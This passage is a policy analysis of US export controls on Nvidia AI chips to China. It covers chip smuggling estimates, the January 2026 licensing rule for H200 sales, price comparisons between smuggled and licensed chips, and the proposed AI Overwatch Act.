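The most direct test of enforcement is whether fewer chips reach China, but existing estimates are too imprecise to show this. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for 2025 runs from 110,000 to 751,000 chips. If BIS had cut smuggling from 280,000 chips to 140,000, the result would still have fallen inside that range. A regular count of missing chips would be more useful. Comparing sellers' serial numbers with inspections and location reports could show what share of the chips sent to Malaysia had disappeared and whether that share was falling. The count would miss any chips that smugglers bought elsewhere.

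Prices are much easier to follow. A researcher could ask the same 20 sellers every month what they charge for a B300 server and subtract the US price. To be useful, the survey would need to record completed sales as well as asking prices, and track changes in sellers' stock. A rising price would suggest that enforcement was working if stock was shrinking, but would point to demand if stock was growing.

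The same survey could also measure delivery times. In 2024, buyers waited weeks for smuggled chips. Another test is how long a new generation of chips takes to reach the black market. Nvidia launched Blackwell in December 2024, and *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) reported the following July that Blackwell's B200 was already widely available in China. Rubin, the next generation, is also barred from China. If Rubin servers took two years after launch to become as common in Shenzhen, Chinese buyers would have waited over a year longer than they did for the B200, even if smugglers eventually delivered just as many.

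## Could licensed sales of less powerful chips to China replace enforcement?

Chinese companies pay smugglers for Nvidia's best chips partly because they can't order them from Nvidia. Letting them buy somewhat weaker chips legally could take business away from smugglers, but it probably couldn't replace enforcement. Chinese companies bought large numbers of Nvidia's H20 legally in 2024 and still paid for smuggled H100s. The United States began licensing a much stronger chip, the H200, in January 2026, but Beijing let in so few that nobody knows how a large legal supply would affect smuggling. Such a supply would probably limit what smugglers could charge, while adding to China's total computing power.

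### The case for selling

A Chinese company that can legally order chips from Nvidia has little reason to pay a broker several times the US price for a server with no warranty. It also has to tell the US government who it is and where the chips will go, which a smuggler's customer never does. If its engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, they are less likely to help Huawei improve Huawei's chips.

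Huang has made the commercial argument for years. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also saw no need for further limits on sales of older Nvidia chips once the administration had restricted remote access.

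Licensed sales also bring in money, though, like fines, it doesn't go to BIS. The government charges a 25 percent tariff on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. A 25 percent charge on all of those sales would be $600 million, about twice what BIS wants for its enforcement unit for a year. The actual revenue could be lower, because a tariff applies to the value of the chips when they enter the country.

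### From the A800 to the H200

The US government has several times changed which chips can legally be sold to China. The October 2022 controls covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia slowed this data exchange on the A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which were otherwise about as powerful as the originals. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

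The October 2023 rule blocked sales of both chips to China by dropping the connection-speed test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 on BIS's performance measure, compared with nearly 16,000 for the H100. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, which makes it much better at running finished AI models than at training new ones.

The Trump administration imposed a license requirement on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would grant the licenses. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. Few sales followed, because Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

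After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. It is "less powerful" only compared with Blackwell and later chips, and the 2022 controls were meant to keep chips like it out of China.

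### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It ended the presumption that the bureau would deny licenses to export certain advanced chips to China. The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.

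The seller also has to meet several conditions.

| Condition | What it involves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American buyers come first | Exports must not delay US orders or use factory capacity needed for them | The seller supplies the supporting data |
| 50 percent cap | Shipments of a model to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to US customers | The limit rises with US sales |
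| Testing | An independent US laboratory checks a sample from each shipment | Confirms what the chip can do, not where it ends up |
| Customer checks | The buyer must screen its own customers and block barred ones | The buyer does the screening, inside China |
| Remote users | The seller must list users from China and six other countries | Users can change after the sale |

The cap is less strict than it sounds because the rule sets no fixed maximum. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers, it could send a million to China. But the cap would stop rising once American buyers moved on to newer chips.

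The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing, which is when the government collects its tariff. The Constitution bars taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips have to pass through the United States first. BIS still presumes it will deny a license if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data center in Malaysia.

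The United States might struggle to monitor licensed chips. BIS would know which company was supposed to have them, but it can inspect a Chinese data center only through arrangements with China's commerce ministry. In October 2026, a procurement notice from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the Entity List, named a Chinese reseller as the supplier of two H200s at 437,350 yuan each. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that the notice didn't confirm delivery or show where the cards came from. BIS couldn't tell from the notice whether the chips were smuggled or were licensed and then resold.

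### Many approvals, few deliveries

By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 21 applications to sell a total of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. The sellers had asked for more than 3.4 million. According to PBS News, the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

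An American license lets a chip be exported, but the chip also needs Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, and Beijing was slow to grant it. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first shipments in August, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explains that Beijing was approving imports case by case and that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

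*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026) cites two people who said that by November, several big internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong. Running those 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would take about 750 megawatts before cooling, assuming 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server. Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong doesn't have enough power for them.

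The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales would cover only 80,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold some of the others in earlier quarters, but it described its H200 shipments as "limited". The stockpile may be smaller than the sources believed, or some of the chips may have come from elsewhere.

Nvidia said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and had no current plans to resume. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason. Beijing's restrictions had already made the business less valuable, and the Megaspeed scandal had made it politically awkward. Huang had resigned five days before the announcement, after admitting to an affair with a business executive whom US authorities suspected of links to Chinese intelligence, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both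 Parties* (2026). The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). The board reinstated Huang on November 23, but Nvidia had not resumed the sales by early December.

### When is the legal chip the better buy?

Legal chips displace smuggled ones only if buyers consider them a good enough substitute at the price. Ignoring legal risk, a buyer who cares mainly about processing power should choose the legal chip if:

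smuggled price ÷ legal price > smuggled performance ÷ legal performance

In 2024, an H20 cost about $12,000, and a smuggled H100 cost little more than its US price of roughly $30,000. The H100 cost 2.5 times as much but had 6.7 times the processing power, so anyone training a large model had good reason to buy from a smuggler. H20s could still work well for a company that only wanted to run finished models. This helps explain how Nvidia could expect to sell more than a million H20s in China that year while smugglers brought in an estimated 140,000 better chips.

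The H200 is a much closer substitute. The next table assumes that a licensed eight-chip server costs $500,000 (the price per server in the Malaysian order plus 25 percent) and that a B300 does the work of 2.5 H200s.

| Date | Smuggled chip | Legal alternative | Price ratio | Performance ratio | Better value for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | H100 | H20 | 2.5 | 6.7 | Smuggled |
| Late 2025 | B300 | H200, if licensed | 1.1 | 2.5 | Smuggled |
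| June 2026 | B300 | H200 | 2.2 | 2.5 | Smuggled, narrowly |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | H200 | 6.4 | 2.5 | Legal |

At the late-2025 price, buyers would still have had good reason to smuggle B300s even if the supply of H200s had been unlimited. At the November 2026 price, a buyer could have bought six licensed H200 servers for the price of one smuggled B300 server and had more than twice the processing power, though the six would have used more electricity and space. But licensed H200s were in short supply.

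Smugglers could respond by cutting their prices. On these assumptions, a B300 server remains competitive at prices up to $1.25 million, so a smuggler who paid $550,000 for one could still make $700,000. Plentiful H200s would therefore reduce the profit from smuggling B300s but wouldn't eliminate it.

Licensed sales would not replace enforcement, but they would make it easier by lowering the price of smuggled chips. Smugglers can lose up to 83 percent of their shipments and still break even at a price of $3.2 million, but only 56 percent at $1.25 million. Enforcement also supports legal sales by keeping smuggled chips expensive, because buyers have little reason to settle for an H200 if a smuggled B300 costs almost the same.

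### What happened after each change

If legal supply undercuts smuggling, black-market activity should fall when Washington allows a better chip and rise when it takes one away.

| Change in legal supply | What happened on the black market |
|---|---|
| A800 and H800 on sale until October 2023 | Reporters in 2023 mostly found sales of tens of chips |
| Only the weaker H20 available in 2024 | Brokers sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time |
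| H20 restricted in April 2025 | B200 servers widely available by July, at about 50 percent above the US price |
| H20 allowed again from July 2025, with few sales | B300 servers sold for about 4 million yuan late in the year |
| H200 licensing from January 2026, with few deliveries | B300 servers reached 7 million yuan by the end of April |
| First H200 deliveries from August 2026 | H200 servers cost over 6 million yuan by late October, three times as much as a year earlier |
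| Nvidia stops H200 shipments in November 2026 | B300 asking prices rose from $2.8 million to over $3 million |

The change between 2023 and 2024 fits the substitution argument best. Chinese companies could legally buy a chip very close to an H100 in 2023 but not in 2024, and smuggling appears to have grown a great deal. But demand for AI chips was also growing rapidly, and smugglers had another year to find suppliers.

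The later changes are less informative. Restricting the H20 in 2025 should have had little effect on the market for B200s if the two chips appealed to different buyers, and there is no good price series from before and after. BIS opened the way for H200 licenses in January 2026, yet an H200 server tripled in price in the year to October 2026. This doesn't show that licensed sales have no effect on prices, because so few licensed chips arrived.

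Blackwell prices rose even faster. AsiaOne reported an October price of more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, about five times the late-2025 price of a B300. The first legal deliveries may have held down H200 prices a little, or buyers may have wanted Blackwells more. We also can't learn much from Nvidia's decision to stop shipments, because BIS restricted remote access in the same week.

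Beijing's import limits have also created a new kind of smuggling. Sources told Reuters that intermediaries had moved small numbers of H200s into the mainland by indirect routes. If those chips were going to buyers the US had approved, the smugglers were evading Chinese controls, not American ones. American enforcement can't do much about demand for this kind of smuggling, and licensing more chips would increase that demand unless Beijing approved more imports.

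### More chips in total

The main objection to licensed sales is that they could give China more computing power than smuggling does. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smugglers brought in the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in 2025. In the first few months of the new policy, BIS approved the sale of 880,000 chips, each at least about as powerful as an H100. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all within a year and smuggling had stopped completely, China would have gained the equivalent of about 380,000 more H100s than it did from smuggling in 2025. If the deliveries were spread over two years, China would gain slightly less each year than it did from smuggling, assuming smuggling stopped completely.

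ChinaTalk estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. If that is right, delivering everything BIS approved would increase China's supply by almost a third, and delivering the 3.4 million chips that the companies requested would more than double it. Licensed sales can therefore reduce smuggling but still fail to limit China's AI capabilities, which was the reason for controlling the chips.

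Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group ARI, says in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* that AI chips are "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports." Representative Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, has clashed with David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, over the H200. Freifeld reports in *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* that Mast praised Trump for blocking Blackwell sales but said he would advise against selling H200s.

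Supporters of licensed sales can reply that selling China some American computing power is better than pushing Chinese companies to build their own. Banning all sales guarantees Huawei a large group of customers who have no alternative, and their money and feedback help it improve. This is a serious long-term drawback because, if Chinese chips became competitive, the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to restrict the supply.

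Beijing's limits on H200 imports weaken this argument. It has held back imports to reduce its reliance on American technology, so it evidently intends to build up its own chipmakers whether or not Washington sells. AsiaOne cites a report from The Information that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total for training models and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running models. That would let China use American chips where its own are weakest and keep the rest of the market for domestic companies. Licensed sales also take little business from Huawei if it can already sell every chip it makes.

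Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products, however. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, many Chinese developers will keep using its software even if they get no H200s. The price of Blackwell servers rose despite these orders.

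### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress now wants more control over which chip sales the administration can license. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three measures planned for the defense bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If it became law in December 2026, the ban would last until at least June 2028. BIS already presumes it will deny licenses for these chips, so the immediate effect would be to stop the administration from relaxing that policy. McGuire supports the bill for that reason.

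The bill has changed considerably since Mast introduced it.

| Version | Blackwell-class chips | H200s and other covered chips |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 bill | All licenses denied until 14 days after Congress receives a national security strategy | The same, then a 30-day congressional review of each license |
| January 2026 House committee text | Barred for at least two years | Congressional review |
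| July 2026 Senate text | Barred for 18 months | Commerce must certify that sales meet several conditions |
| December 2026 plan | Barred for at least 18 months | 30 days for Congress to block a license |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would have canceled every license already issued for covered chips, including any for H200s. It also covered chips as weak as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The committee's version included the two-year bar on Blackwells, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

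Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got an 18-month version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill. In his summary, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), he presents it as writing Trump's policy into law. Before licensing weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify that the sales wouldn't reduce American supply or help unauthorized users gain remote access, and it could not issue blanket approvals. The summary doesn't mention canceling existing licenses. Faisal reports that the version headed for the final defense bill also targets remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers.

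The 30-day review copies a process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Commerce would send Congress each proposed license, and Congress could block it by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval within 30 days, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill. The president could veto the resolution, and probably would, since his own administration had proposed the sale. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him, and it has never blocked an arms sale this way.

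The review could still change what the administration is willing to approve. Under the December 2025 text, Commerce would have to tell the relevant committees who was buying, how many chips they would get and why the sale wouldn't help China's military. The public learned the details of the H200 approvals only in November 2026, at least six months after BIS granted them. An official who had to justify selling 150,000 chips to Tencent before the sale might approve fewer. The review wouldn't affect smugglers, such as a broker with a shell company in Malaysia, because they don't apply for licenses.
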